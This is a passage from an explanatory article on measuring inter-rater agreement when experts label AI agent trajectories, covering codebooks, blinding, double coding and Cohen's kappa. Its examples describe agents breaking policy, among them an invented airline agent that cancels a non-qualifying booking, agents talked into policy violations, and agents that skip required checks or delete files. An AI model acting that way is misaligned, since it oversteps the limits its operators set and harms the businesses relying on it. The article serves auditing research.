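# Inter-rater agreement for expert audit labels on AI agents: double coding, Cohen's kappa, binding arbitration and separated audit groups

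## What audit labels on agent behaviour are and why two people assign them

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same material reach the same judgement. Researchers measure it where judgements depend on interpretation, as in medical diagnosis and the coding of interviews, and it now matters for audits of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a database, a browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. An expert who audits an agent reads the record of a run and attaches a label to it, such as "policy violation". The label then serves as data, and its value depends partly on whether a second expert reading the same record would attach the same label.

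### The record and the label

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: instructions, messages, tool calls, results and final state. It can contain a few tool calls or thousands of steps. Most benchmarks reduce this record to pass or fail, which can hide problems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read runs from the airline section of tau-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. They found faults in 25 of the section's 50 tasks, including expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

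An audit label is a category that a trained annotator assigns to all or part of a trajectory after checking it against written criteria. The following invented trajectory is an example of what an annotator reviews.

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel her flight because her plans have changed. The airline permits cancellation in four cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. *PolicyGuard* (2026) condenses this rule from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The agent looks up the booking and finds an economy ticket, booked nine days ago without insurance, for a flight the airline has not cancelled. It calls the cancellation tool anyway. The tool returns a success message because it executes any well-formed request. The benchmark's booking software does not check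 the cancellation rules either, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy document warns of this twice. The agent confirms the cancellation, the customer thanks it, and the conversation ends.

The annotator reads all of this alongside the policy text. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied 2,160 runs in tau2-bench and prepared packets on 120 of them for two annotators. Each packet contained the policy, the customer's circumstances, the full transcript, every tool call that changed data, and the facts about what had changed. A check before labelling began showed that the packets cut long tool results short, so Im regenerated them all. In the invented run, a cut just before the purchase date would have hidden a fact that the label depends on.

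### One run, several questions

The customer got what she wanted, and the airline refunded a fare that it was entitled to keep. Whether the agent did well depends on what the auditor asks. Im asked the annotators three questions. Did the agent correctly handle a legitimate request, or properly refuse an illegitimate one? Did it comply with the policy? Did it make the right decision about whether to change the data? The table applies these questions to the invented run and two variants, alongside the cruder question of whether the customer got her way.

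| Run | Customer got what she asked for | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels a booking that does not qualify | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent politely refuses to cancel it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer booked this morning; agent cancels without checking the date | Yes | Yes | Depends on the criteria | Yes |

An auditor who thinks the task is to do what the customer wants passes the first run and fails the second, which is the reverse of what the airline needs. The answers to Im's three questions match in each of the first two rows, but they can differ. If the agent confirms a permitted request and then applies it to the wrong item, the policy counts as followed under Im's guideline, but the other two answers are "no".

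Research has found cases like the one in the third row. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for runs in which the agent skipped a required check and reached the correct outcome by luck. Depending on the model, these made up 8% to 17% of the successful runs that involved a change to the data. If a customer had lied about the booking date, the same conduct would have led to a forbidden cancellation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a milder case, in which an agent got a perfect benchmark score on an airline run but never re-read the booking after cancelling it, a step that the paper's own checker had predicted for the run. Auditors can reasonably differ over whether such an omission counts as a violation, so they need to settle the matter in writing before labelling starts.

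### Codebook and unit of labelling

A codebook contains the written definitions, decision rules and examples that annotators use to assign labels. For *DigitalCoach* (2026), a study of how people and agents coach computer users, three researchers read 200 turns of dialogue, merged overlapping categories and wrote a name, a definition and an example for each remaining category. An audit also needs decision rules. Im's annotators first established what the policy permits, then whether its preconditions held, and finally compared the agent's actions with both. Separate rules covered awkward cases, such as a customer who leaves before the agent can act.

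Some rules change how many errors are counted. Under the criteria of *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a failed search or a mistake the agent recovers from is not in itself an error. Im and the second annotator adopted a similar rule partway through, after disagreeing often about policy compliance. They decided to judge the state at the end of the conversation and disregard missteps the agent had corrected. If the invented agent had first promised a refund, then read the booking and refused, the run would comply with the policy under that rule, but a stricter codebook would record the false promise as a violation.

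The codebook also sets the unit of labelling, which is the part of a trajectory that one label covers. The unit may be the whole run, a single step such as one tool call, or a single claim within a message. For the invented run, a whole-run label would be "violation". Step labels would mark the cancellation call but not the lookup before it. If the agent had also told the customer that her ticket was refundable, a claim label could mark that sentence as false.

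Whole-run labels are the simplest to count. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 1,000 trajectories a single verdict, safe or unsafe, and labels no steps. Such labels can hide faults in the middle of a run that ends well. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a run that gets the whole-run label "correct" because several cooperating agents answer a trivia question correctly, despite eight wasted search cycles and a verification step whose answer contradicts the reasoning just before it. Some schemes combine step-by-step review with a whole-run label. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) checked every step for hallucinations (roughly, content without a basis in the facts) but recorded only whether the run as a whole contained any.

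Annotators can disagree more when they label finer units. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer-science students traced failed runs back to their root cause. Pairs of annotators named the same responsible role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3%, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Picking one step out of a long history is harder than answering yes or no about a run, so these figures do not apply to simpler labels. They suggest that an auditor should choose a fine unit only when the audit needs to locate the fault.

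### What the labels are for

The most direct use of audit labels is to calculate a misbehaviour rate, the share of runs that carry a given label. These rates can be used to compare agents. Kirgis and colleagues estimated how often simulated customers talked each agent into breaking an airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke it about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two had roughly equal benchmark scores, so a company choosing one for its help desk would miss this difference if it compared only the scores.

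Kirgis and colleagues assigned most of those labels with an automatic judge, a language model instructed to read a trajectory and return a verdict. Large audits commonly do the same. Simpler programs can assign labels in the clearest categories. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) detects by direct comparison whether a coding agent has deleted a file that it should have kept. For vaguer categories, such as needless changes to the computer's settings, it also uses a judge.

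Auditors therefore also use human labels to test the judges. Im's annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the data. The main judge, a small model, passed all 11, and a much stronger one passed six. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators had found correct on every question. Without human labels, this last configuration would have looked like a success. An error in those labels would also carry over to every judge that an auditor tunes to match them.

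### Reliability and validity

Whether audit labels can be trusted depends on their reliability and validity. Labels are reliable to the extent that another qualified annotator would assign the same ones, and valid to the extent that they capture the property the auditor set out to measure.

Labels can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two annotators both assume that the airline's cancellation tool would have rejected a forbidden request. Whenever they see its success message, they mark the policy as followed. They agree on every run, report no violations and are wrong about each forbidden cancellation. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. Similarly, Im's main judge, which is software, repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but matched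 the benchmark's comparison of final database states on only 56.2%.

The opposite failure, a correct rate drawn from unreliable labels, is less obvious. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a violation. Two annotators each miss five violations and wrongly flag five clean runs, and they never make an error on the same run. Both report the correct rate of 20%, yet they disagree about 20 of the runs. An auditor who used their labels to test a judge or choose runs for repair would be misled. Real errors seldom cancel out so exactly. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, because inconsistent labels mean either that some annotators are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the data.

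### What one annotator cannot show

A single set of labels contains no information about either property. Rabinovich and colleagues needed human labels to test their method of finding skipped checks, so one of them annotated about 400 runs, 200 from each of two agents. The rate of lucky outcomes was 7% for both agents. That is at most 14 runs per agent, so a second reader who rejected five of them would cut that agent's rate by more than a third. The labels may well be reliable, since the definition is fairly mechanical (whether the agent retrieved the necessary information before it changed the data), but there is no way to tell with one annotator. Having the same person label the runs twice wouldn't have helped much, because people, like Im's judge, can make the same mistake each time.

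How often two readers disagree varies too much for an auditor to assume a rate. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator read 30% of the runs from three agents that operate computer programs. The two readers agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent. Im's annotators agreed about the task on 84.2% of runs, but in their first round they agreed about policy compliance on only 65.0%, working from the same document. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had two paid online annotators rate each of 53 transcripts of agents trying to sway one another. The pairs gave the same answer to 68% of the questions in one part and 76% in the other, and they agreed with each other less often than with the automatic scorer they were checking. They were not trained auditors, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

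Validity is even harder to examine from one set of labels, because every label mixes the codebook's wording with the annotator's own reading of it. Adding a second annotator starts to separate the two. Each disagreement identifies a run where an annotator made a mistake or the criteria don't settle the label. Im's rule about corrected missteps came from such disagreements. The auditor learns less from agreement, since both annotators may have made the same mistake.

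An auditor can address these uncertainties one at a time. Two annotators first label the same trajectories independently, to check whether a second qualified reader reaches the same result. A statistic such as Cohen's kappa then estimates how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Where they differ, a third annotator makes a binding decision, known as arbitration, on which label enters the analysis. A separate group inside the organisation, whose members neither built the agent nor wrote the codebook, may then label the same sample again, to check whether the results depend on who labelled it. Each practice has its own literature, but the full sequence is not an established standard.

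## How double coding is carried out

In double coding, two annotators label the same items independently, without seeing each other's labels. Their agreement is informative to an auditor only if they reached the same answer from the record and the codebook alone. They can also agree because they talked, both saw an automatic verdict, or had already labelled the same runs together. Most steps of the procedure exist to rule out such causes, and the order of the steps matters as much as their content. The sequence below combines practices from several studies.

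### Drafting, practising and freezing

Double coding starts with a draft codebook. According to *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson on research methods, each code needs a name, a definition of one or two sentences, an example that fits and an example that does not. The counterexample is easy to leave out. For "policy violation" in the airline audit, it might be a run in which the agent is rude to a customer but cancels a booking that qualifies for cancellation. Without it, one annotator may consistently count rudeness as a violation while the other consistently does not. A language model can help draft the codebook. Claude wrote the first version of Im's, though the two human annotators produced every label.

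Definitions alone rarely settle borderline cases. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,593 failure records from research papers and GitHub into 65 types, and they needed written rules for the boundaries. When a tool call fails, for example, the failure counts as the agent's if the agent made up one of the values it sent, and as external if the request was valid but the outside service was down. If the service returned a malformed answer and the agent did not check it, both contributed and the failure may count as mixed. The log can look much the same in all three cases, so two annotators who had only the heading "tool failure" would have to guess what the auditor wanted to know.

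The annotators then try the codebook on practice items and compare their answers. This catches misunderstandings of the instructions, which would otherwise look like disagreements about the agent. In the pilot run by Li and colleagues, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They attributed this largely to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories, and rewrote the rules before the main labelling. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a conversational agent for career reflection against its system prompt, the written instructions given to it. Their two annotators practised on 40 messages and revised the codebook wherever they differed.

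Practice items should not count towards the reported agreement. The annotators have already discussed them, so their agreement on these items is weak evidence about the codebook. Im used a single practice run from outside the main sample. One run is enough for annotators to learn the form, but it can expose few of the places where a policy is open to interpretation. Im's annotators found many of those places later, in the real data.

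After practice, the auditor freezes the codebook by fixing its wording under a version number. If the rules change during labelling, the same label can mean different things on different days, and a rise in violations could reflect a change in either the agents' behaviour or the way annotators label it. Freezing also prevents an auditor from loosening a rule after seeing that it produces an unwelcome misbehaviour rate.

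When a rule changes, the auditor needs to reapply it to everything already labelled. Li and colleagues went back over earlier records each time they added, renamed, split or merged a category. They froze their list only when a full pass found no recurring failures that lacked a category. Im amended the codebook twice after freezing it and published both changes. The first, the rule about corrected missteps, led both annotators to relabel all 120 runs on policy compliance. The second, made at the final meeting about disagreements, requires the agent to carry out a request the customer has fully confirmed, even if the customer then leaves the conversation. Im applied this rule to all seven runs it affected and gave a written reason for each. Because the annotators had measured their agreement before that meeting, the agreement figures are based on a slightly different codebook from the one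 used for the final labels.

### Choosing the runs and hiding the answers

An auditor who picks runs by hand may unintentionally choose clear ones, and agreement on those makes the codebook look more reliable than it is. A random draw prevents this. A stratified draw, which divides the runs into groups and samples from each, also ensures that small groups are included. Im grouped 2,160 runs by domain (airline or retail), active safeguards and how the automatic evaluators had disagreed. He then drew 120 runs and recorded a weight for each group, so that the sample could be used to estimate results for all 2,160.

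Stratifying can affect agreement between annotators, because a sample that overrepresents runs on which automatic evaluators disagree may also overrepresent runs on which people disagree. Im used the weights to estimate how well the automatic evaluators performed, but the figures for agreement between the annotators count each of the 120 runs equally. They describe this sample, and the annotators might have agreed more or less often across all 2,160 runs.

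The precision of an agreement estimate depends on how many items both annotators label, and hardly on their share of the data. Nepal and colleagues make this point about their audit, in which two people labelled 200 of 17,930 messages, or about 1%. If annotators agree on 90% of 200 randomly drawn items, the margin of error is about four percentage points, whether the full collection holds 2,000 items or 200,000.

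Before giving the runs to the annotators, the auditor removes anything that could suggest an answer. This is called blinding. Im's packets left out the model's name, which safeguards were active, the verdicts of all four automatic evaluators and the benchmark's expected answer. A separate file, which the annotators never saw, linked each packet to its original run.

Each omission guards against a particular error. An annotator who knows that a run comes from a highly regarded model may read an odd tool call charitably. An annotator who sees that the automatic judge passed a run may search it less carefully for violations. The human labels would then partly reflect the judge's verdicts and could no longer be used to test it. The benchmark's expected answer is even more tempting to follow, because it looks authoritative. An annotator who had seen the faulty answers that Kirgis and colleagues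 found in tau-bench might well have repeated the mistakes.

Blinding cannot hide everything from annotators. They need to read the full conversation, and a model's style may reveal which model it is. One of the annotators in Im's study was also the author, who had built the evaluators and run the experiments. The packets could hide the evaluators' verdicts from him, but he already knew how the evaluators worked.

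### Labelling apart, then comparing

The annotators now label the same packets alone, and they do not discuss any item until both have finished. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* describes the most common mistake as talking through each item before writing down supposedly independent labels, then reporting high agreement as proof that the codebook is clear. That agreement shows only that the two people can agree after talking. An auditor needs to know whether a third person, working alone with only the codebook, would reach the same labels.

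Each annotator then hands in a complete set of labels, which nobody may edit. Otherwise, an annotator who saw a colleague's labels could change one of their own to match, and the disagreement would not be counted. Im published both original sets, so anyone can recompute the agreement. Im also fixed the final labels before comparing the automatic evaluators with them, which prevents a researcher from settling a doubtful run in favour of a preferred evaluator.

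Once the labels are locked, the auditor calculates agreement separately for each question. The annotators then discuss the items on which they differ. If they talked first, they could no longer measure how well the codebook works without discussion. When agreement is low, *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* suggests finding the definition that caused the most disagreements and rewriting it with an example and a counterexample.

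### The tau2-bench annotation study

Im's study applied the whole sequence to 120 real agent runs. The annotators were Im and a product manager at the same company who had not helped design the method, the experiments or the evaluators. Each answered three yes-or-no questions about every run, which gave 360 pairs of labels. The table shows their agreement before they settled any disputes. Im had decided before the study to report both kappa and AC1, an alternative that reacts less strongly when one answer dominates.

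| Question | Round | Same answer | Runs in dispute | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task handled correctly | First | 84.2% | 19 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy followed | First | 65.0% | 42 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy followed | Second | 74.2% | 31 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Right decision on the data | First | 75.0% | 30 | 0.477 | 0.526 |

The annotators disagreed most often about policy compliance. Im had decided in advance that if agreement was low, they would meet once to discuss the criteria and then independently label the policy question again, a procedure known as recalibration. They would not keep repeating it to reach a target. At the meeting, they adopted the rule about disregarding corrected missteps.

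Recalibration reduced the number of disputed runs from 42 to 31, about a quarter of the total, yet kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Some conduct that was unacceptable under the old rule was acceptable under the new one, so both annotators answered "yes" more often, each on at least 69% of the runs. Two people who mostly say "yes" will often agree by chance. The published figures imply that the agreement expected from chance rose from about 49% to about 63%, which cancelled out the gain in raw agreement. AC1, by contrast, nearly doubled. The number of disputed runs is easier to interpret than either statistic.

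Even 74.2% may overstate the agreement. In the second round the annotators relabelled the same 120 runs, which they may have had in mind when they agreed on the new rule. Two people reading these runs for the first time with the revised codebook might agree less often. However, Im allowed only one extra round, so the annotators could not keep repeating the process until agreement looked good.

At the end, 80 of the 360 labels were still in dispute, spread over 62 runs. The annotators had agreed on the first question in 84.2% of the 120 runs, but on all three questions in only 58. They took the 62 disputed runs to an adjudication meeting, where they went back to the evidence and wrote down a reason for each decision. They could have left a label undecided but never did. Because agreement about policy was weak, Im ranks the automatic evaluators on the other two questions but makes no claim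 about their ranking on policy compliance.

### Revising until the annotators agree

Some researchers revise the codebook until the labellers agree. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out scientific research from the first idea to a written report. Three experts independently labelled 50 trajectories, chosen from 800, against a list of failure patterns that eventually numbered 45. They then added, merged and clarified categories, and measured their agreement again. After five rounds they reached consensus, with a kappa of 0.85.

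That is far higher than anything in Im's table, but it measures something different. Fei and colleagues describe a single sample of 50 trajectories, mention no new ones for the later rounds, and report no kappa for the first four rounds. By the fifth, the experts would have known these trajectories well and would have shaped the categories partly around their disagreements about them.

Relabeling the same runs after discussing disagreements can greatly inflate measured agreement. Suppose two annotators label 50 runs and disagree about 12. They discuss the 12, settle each one and add a note about it to the codebook. When they label the same 50 runs again, they remember their decisions and agree on all of them. The notes may be so specific that they help with no other run. In that case, the second round measured only the annotators' memory of their discussion, and a new sample of 50 from the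 same source would again produce about 12 disagreements.

Another cause besides memory is that, according to *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, annotators who compare results sharpen their shared understanding of the categories even if nobody changes the written codebook. This improves their work but doesn't help someone who receives only the codebook. Continuing until agreement is high and then stopping adds a further bias, because annotators are then more likely to report a round in which agreement was high by luck.

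The figure of 0.85 therefore supports only the claim that three experts who developed a list of failures together can apply it consistently to trajectories they know. It does not show how well a fourth expert would agree with them on the other 750. This limit is easy to miss in an appendix to the study, which reports 0.85 as the agreement among three experts who annotated independently and does not mention the rounds. Fei and colleagues warn that patterns requiring a judgement about the agent's reasoning are less certain than those that leave a visible trace, such as code that contradicts the report, but they give no separate agreement figures for the two kinds.

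Revising a codebook repeatedly is harmless if the annotators measure final agreement on fresh items. After revising their codebook on 40 practice messages, Nepal and colleagues had both annotators label 200 new ones. Kappa was at least 0.65 for ten of the twelve labels they assessed with it, but only 0.34 for "challenge", which marks messages where the agent raises a doubt that the participant had not voiced. The label is rare, which lowers kappa, but they also call it the hardest judgement in the codebook. If the annotators had gone over the same messages until they agreed, the results might not have shown this weakness.

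Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, followed the same order on a smaller scale. They were building a vocabulary for what agents do, using sentences about agents from research papers. Two of them used 30 sentences to clarify the definitions, fixed the codebook and then independently labelled 20 sentences they had not seen. Kappa was 0.87 for broad categories and 0.72 for finer ones. This design avoids the problem of familiar items, but with only 20 sentences, one changed label would move the observed agreement by five percentage points.

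An auditor who expects to revise the codebook can set aside several batches of unread runs at the start. Each round of revision uses up one batch, and the auditor reports the agreement measured on the last batch.

### Labelling only part of the data twice

Long trajectories take time to read, so many projects double-code only some of them. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents that operate desktop programs recover from their own errors. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the failed runs of six agents. For each run, an annotator recorded which task requirements the agent had met, the step that caused the failure, the step where it became visible and the type of error. For three of the agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30% of the trajectories, spread across task categories, and a third resolved any disagreement. Kappa for whether the agent had completed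 the task ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

Double-coding a well-chosen subset of runs can show how often two annotators agree, but it doesn't correct labels outside the subset. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 runs and double-codes a random 300. The two annotators disagree on 30, and a third person settles those. A second annotator would probably also have disputed about 70 of the remaining 700, but those runs keep the first annotator's label. The auditor can report this estimate, but can identify those runs only by having a second annotator label all 700.

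The double-coded subset also has to cover whatever the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Hu and colleagues double-coded no runs from GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi-K3, the three strongest agents in their comparison. All three could act through the command line as well as the screen, whereas two of the three double-coded agents used only the screen. Annotators may find one kind of record harder to read than the other, so the kappa values may not apply to the three strongest agents.

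A larger gap is that *CUA-Recovery* reports agreement only on task completion, while several of its main findings depend on other labels. These include the findings that faulty planning and perception account for 57.3% of root causes and that an error typically takes 17 steps to become evident. Annotators often disagree about where a failure began, as those in *LongRCA Bench* did, so good agreement on completion is weak evidence that a second annotator would have traced the failures to the same steps.

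Pooled agreement among ten annotators may look high even if one of them applies the codebook differently from the other nine, leaving a tenth of the labels following another standard. An auditor can check for this by including every annotator's work in the double-coded portion and calculating agreement for each person.

### A language model as the second annotator

A language model can read thousands of trajectories cheaply, so it is an obvious candidate for the second annotator. Li and colleagues had one person label the failure records and DeepSeek-V3.1 review all of them, with a majority vote over three attempts at each record. Kappa between the human and the model was 0.72 for the failure types in research papers and 0.81 for those from GitHub.

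They explicitly avoid calling agreement between the model and a human "inter-rater reliability", with good reason. The model may match the human because both recognise the same failure, or because certain words in the record tend to occur with a certain label. The majority vote makes the model's answers more consistent but does not add a second opinion. The human and model labels may also not be entirely independent, since the project used a language model to suggest candidate labels.

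Li and colleagues then had a second person label 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the literature. This person had practised on separate records and did not see the earlier labels or the model's output. For failure types in the literature, kappa was 0.72 both between the two humans and between human and model. For GitHub, it was 0.65 between the two humans, well below the 0.81 between human and model. The comparison is not exact because the human check covered only a sample, but an audit that used only the model to check the labels would have reported the higher GitHub figure.

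Two humans can also agree with each other more than a model agrees with a human. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the two humans reached a kappa of 0.87 on broad categories, while a model and the main human annotator reached 0.74. Because the direction of this gap changes from one project to the next, an auditor cannot correct for it and can learn how well two people agree only by having two people label the runs.

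Testing a model only on items that human annotators agreed on can make it look better than the humans. Nepal and colleagues wanted models to label all 17,930 messages and first tested them against the two human annotators, using only messages on which both humans had agreed. For "challenge", the humans' agreement with each other was 0.34, while the chosen model scored 0.85 against the agreed labels. The second figure comes from an easier test because it leaves out the messages that divided the humans. It shows that the model can recognise the clear cases. Nobody has established the right labels for the disputed messages, although the model went on to label messages of that kind throughout the collection.

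### Drafts written by a model

Alternatively, a model drafts the labels and people correct them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a dataset of 1,794 trajectories, containing more than 63,000 steps, from coding agents that work through a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed every failed trajectory in full, checked the evidence and finalised each label. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, including 0.83 for the root cause of the failure.

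Two people read all 1,184 failed trajectories rather than a sample, which makes this design stronger than most in one respect. But both started from the same model-generated draft, so neither was independent of the model, even though they were independent of each other. If both had accepted every suggestion without reading it, they would have agreed perfectly.

Agreement can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a violation and the draft misses ten of them. Each annotator finds a different two of the missed violations and changes nothing else. They agree on 96 runs, with a kappa of 0.81. But the draft has led both to miss the same six of the 20 violations, which can't be detected from their agreement.

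Drafts may influence annotators even more when a label has several defensible answers. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators for the step at which a decisive error occurred and the step after which the agent never recovered. Without a draft, one annotator might choose step 6 and another step 9. If the draft proposes step 7, both may accept it because neither can say it is wrong. Agreement on these labels was 0.94 or higher, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Clear definitions and the shared draft may both have contributed, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how well annotators agreed without the draft, so the two effects cannot be separated.

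An auditor who needs draft labels to make the work affordable can measure how much the drafts influence annotators. The simplest way is to withhold the draft for a random portion of the runs and compare agreement with and without it. Another is to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many each annotator corrects, which shows how closely the annotators read. The auditor then has to correct any planted errors that remain before using the data.

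## How Cohen's kappa is calculated

Once both annotators have locked their labels, an auditor can count how often they agree. But annotators who favour the same answer will often agree by chance, as Im's second round showed. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) proposed a statistic that accounts for this, now called Cohen's kappa. It is the agreement two annotators reached beyond chance, divided by the most they could have reached beyond chance.

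### From a table of counts to kappa

Suppose annotators A and B independently label the same 200 trajectories as "violation" or "no violation", with these results.

| | B: violation | B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: no violation | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They give the same label to 30 + 140 = 170 runs, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 170/200 = 0.85.

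Chance agreement, p_e, is the proportion of runs on which A and B would be expected to agree if their labels were unrelated. A flagged 40 runs (20%) and B flagged 50 (25%). If the labels were unrelated, B would flag about a quarter of the 40 runs that A flagged (10) and pass about three-quarters of the 160 that A passed (120). The two would then agree on about 130 of the 200 runs without any shared reading of the policy, so p_e = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65.

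That leaves 70 runs on which they could have agreed beyond chance. They actually agreed on 170 runs, 40 more than the 130 expected, and 40 out of 70 is 0.57. The formula does the same calculation with proportions:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Without correcting for chance agreement, an auditor cannot fairly compare agreement across audits that use different labels. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people who pick labels evenly at random agree half the time with two categories but a third of the time with three. An audit with a yes-or-no label would therefore tend to look more reliable than one with three severity levels, even if the annotators worked equally well. Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is.

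### What the values mean

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on every item. A and B could not have reached 1 because they flagged different numbers of runs. Even if all of A's 40 violations were among B's 50, they would still disagree on the other ten. Observed agreement would then be 0.95 and kappa 0.86, the highest value possible with these totals. A low kappa can therefore arise partly because one annotator is stricter than the other, which an auditor can check by comparing the totals.

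A kappa of 0 means that the annotators agreed exactly as often as expected by chance, which can still be fairly high. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, two observers each rate 80% of cases as "appropriate". They would agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 68% agreement would give a kappa of 0.

Kappa falls below 0 when annotators agree less often than chance would predict. If none of A's 40 violations had been among B's 50, the two annotators would have agreed on only 110 runs and kappa would have been −0.29. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, suggest that a negative value may mean one observer has misread the scale, for instance by using it backwards. In an audit, one annotator might use "yes" to mean "policy followed" while the other uses it to mean "policy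 violated".

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator's label frequencies stayed the same but the labels had no link to the runs. An auditor could simulate it by writing B's 50 "violation" and 150 "no violation" labels on cards, shuffling them and dealing one to each run. Over many shuffles, the cards would match A's labels on 130 runs on average. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, stresses that this baseline does not imply that any annotator made arbitrary judgements. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 130 of the 170 agreements were luck, since A and B may have had good reasons for all of them.

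Another coefficient, S, calculates chance agreement as if each annotator picked every label with equal probability. With two labels, the annotators would agree by chance on half of the runs, so S is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise S simply by adding categories that nobody uses. If three unused labels were added here, the expected agreement would fall to 0.20 and S would rise to 0.81, while kappa would stay at 0.57.

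### How precise the estimate is

The 200 trajectories are a sample, and another 200 from the same source would give a somewhat different kappa. The standard error measures how much kappa would typically vary between such samples. A simple formula for large samples is:

standard error = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) ) = √( 0.85 × 0.15 / (200 × 0.35²) ) ≈ 0.072

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated kappa of 0.57, from about 0.43 to 0.71. The true kappa could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than the estimate.

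The simple formula for the standard error is only an approximation. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) showed that this formula, which Cohen originally proposed, rests on contradictory assumptions. It usually makes the interval too wide. In the paper's example of 200 cases in three categories, the correction reduces the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. For A and B, the correction reduces it from 0.072 to 0.069, which barely changes the interval. Statistical software can handle the longer, corrected formula, so there is little reason to use the simple one except for a quick check by hand.

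Sample size makes a much larger difference. If A and B had labelled only 50 trajectories, with the same proportions in each cell, kappa would still be 0.57, but its standard error would double to 0.144 and the interval would run from 0.29 to 0.85. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

In Im's results, kappa for policy compliance fell from 0.317 to 0.306 after the annotators revised their rule. With 120 runs, the simple formula gives the first figure a standard error of about 0.085, so a fall of 0.011 is far too small to show that the annotators' agreement had become worse.

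An auditor can also work backwards from the precision they need. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, used the corrected formula to produce tables for two annotators and two labels. The auditor chooses an acceptable standard error and looks up a value, Q, for the kappa and label frequencies they expect. The number of items needed is Q divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose an auditor expects a kappa of about 0.6 and wants an interval of roughly 0.1 on either side, which requires a standard error of 0.05. Cantor's tables then imply these sample sizes:

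| Share of runs each annotator flags | Q | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.640 | 256 |
| 20% | 1.018 | 408 |
| 10% | 1.835 | 734 |

These sample sizes are larger than those in most of the agent studies described so far. An auditor with a smaller sample can still report kappa, but should not treat a small difference between two kappas as meaningful.

Some software also tests whether kappa differs significantly from zero. In *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) consider this test of little interest because trained raters should obviously do better than chance. They recommend a lower bound on kappa instead. For A and B, the lower end of the interval is 0.43, and an auditor can ask whether that much agreement would be good enough for the purpose.

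### Several runs from the same task

All of these intervals assume that the items are independent. In audits of AI agents they often aren't, because benchmarks commonly run each task several times or give the same task to several agents. Suppose the 200 trajectories are four runs of each of 50 tasks. If one task depends on an ambiguous refund rule, A and B may disagree about all four of its runs for the same reason, and those four disagreements would provide little more information than one.

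Medical researchers face the same difficulty when two doctors examine both eyes of each patient. Banerjee and colleagues warn that treating the eyes as unrelated cases can make the confidence interval for kappa unrealistically narrow. The value of kappa doesn't change, because it depends only on the counts.

One remedy is to resample whole clusters, here the tasks, instead of single runs. Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, sets out the procedure, known as the clustered bootstrap. For the example, it would work as follows:

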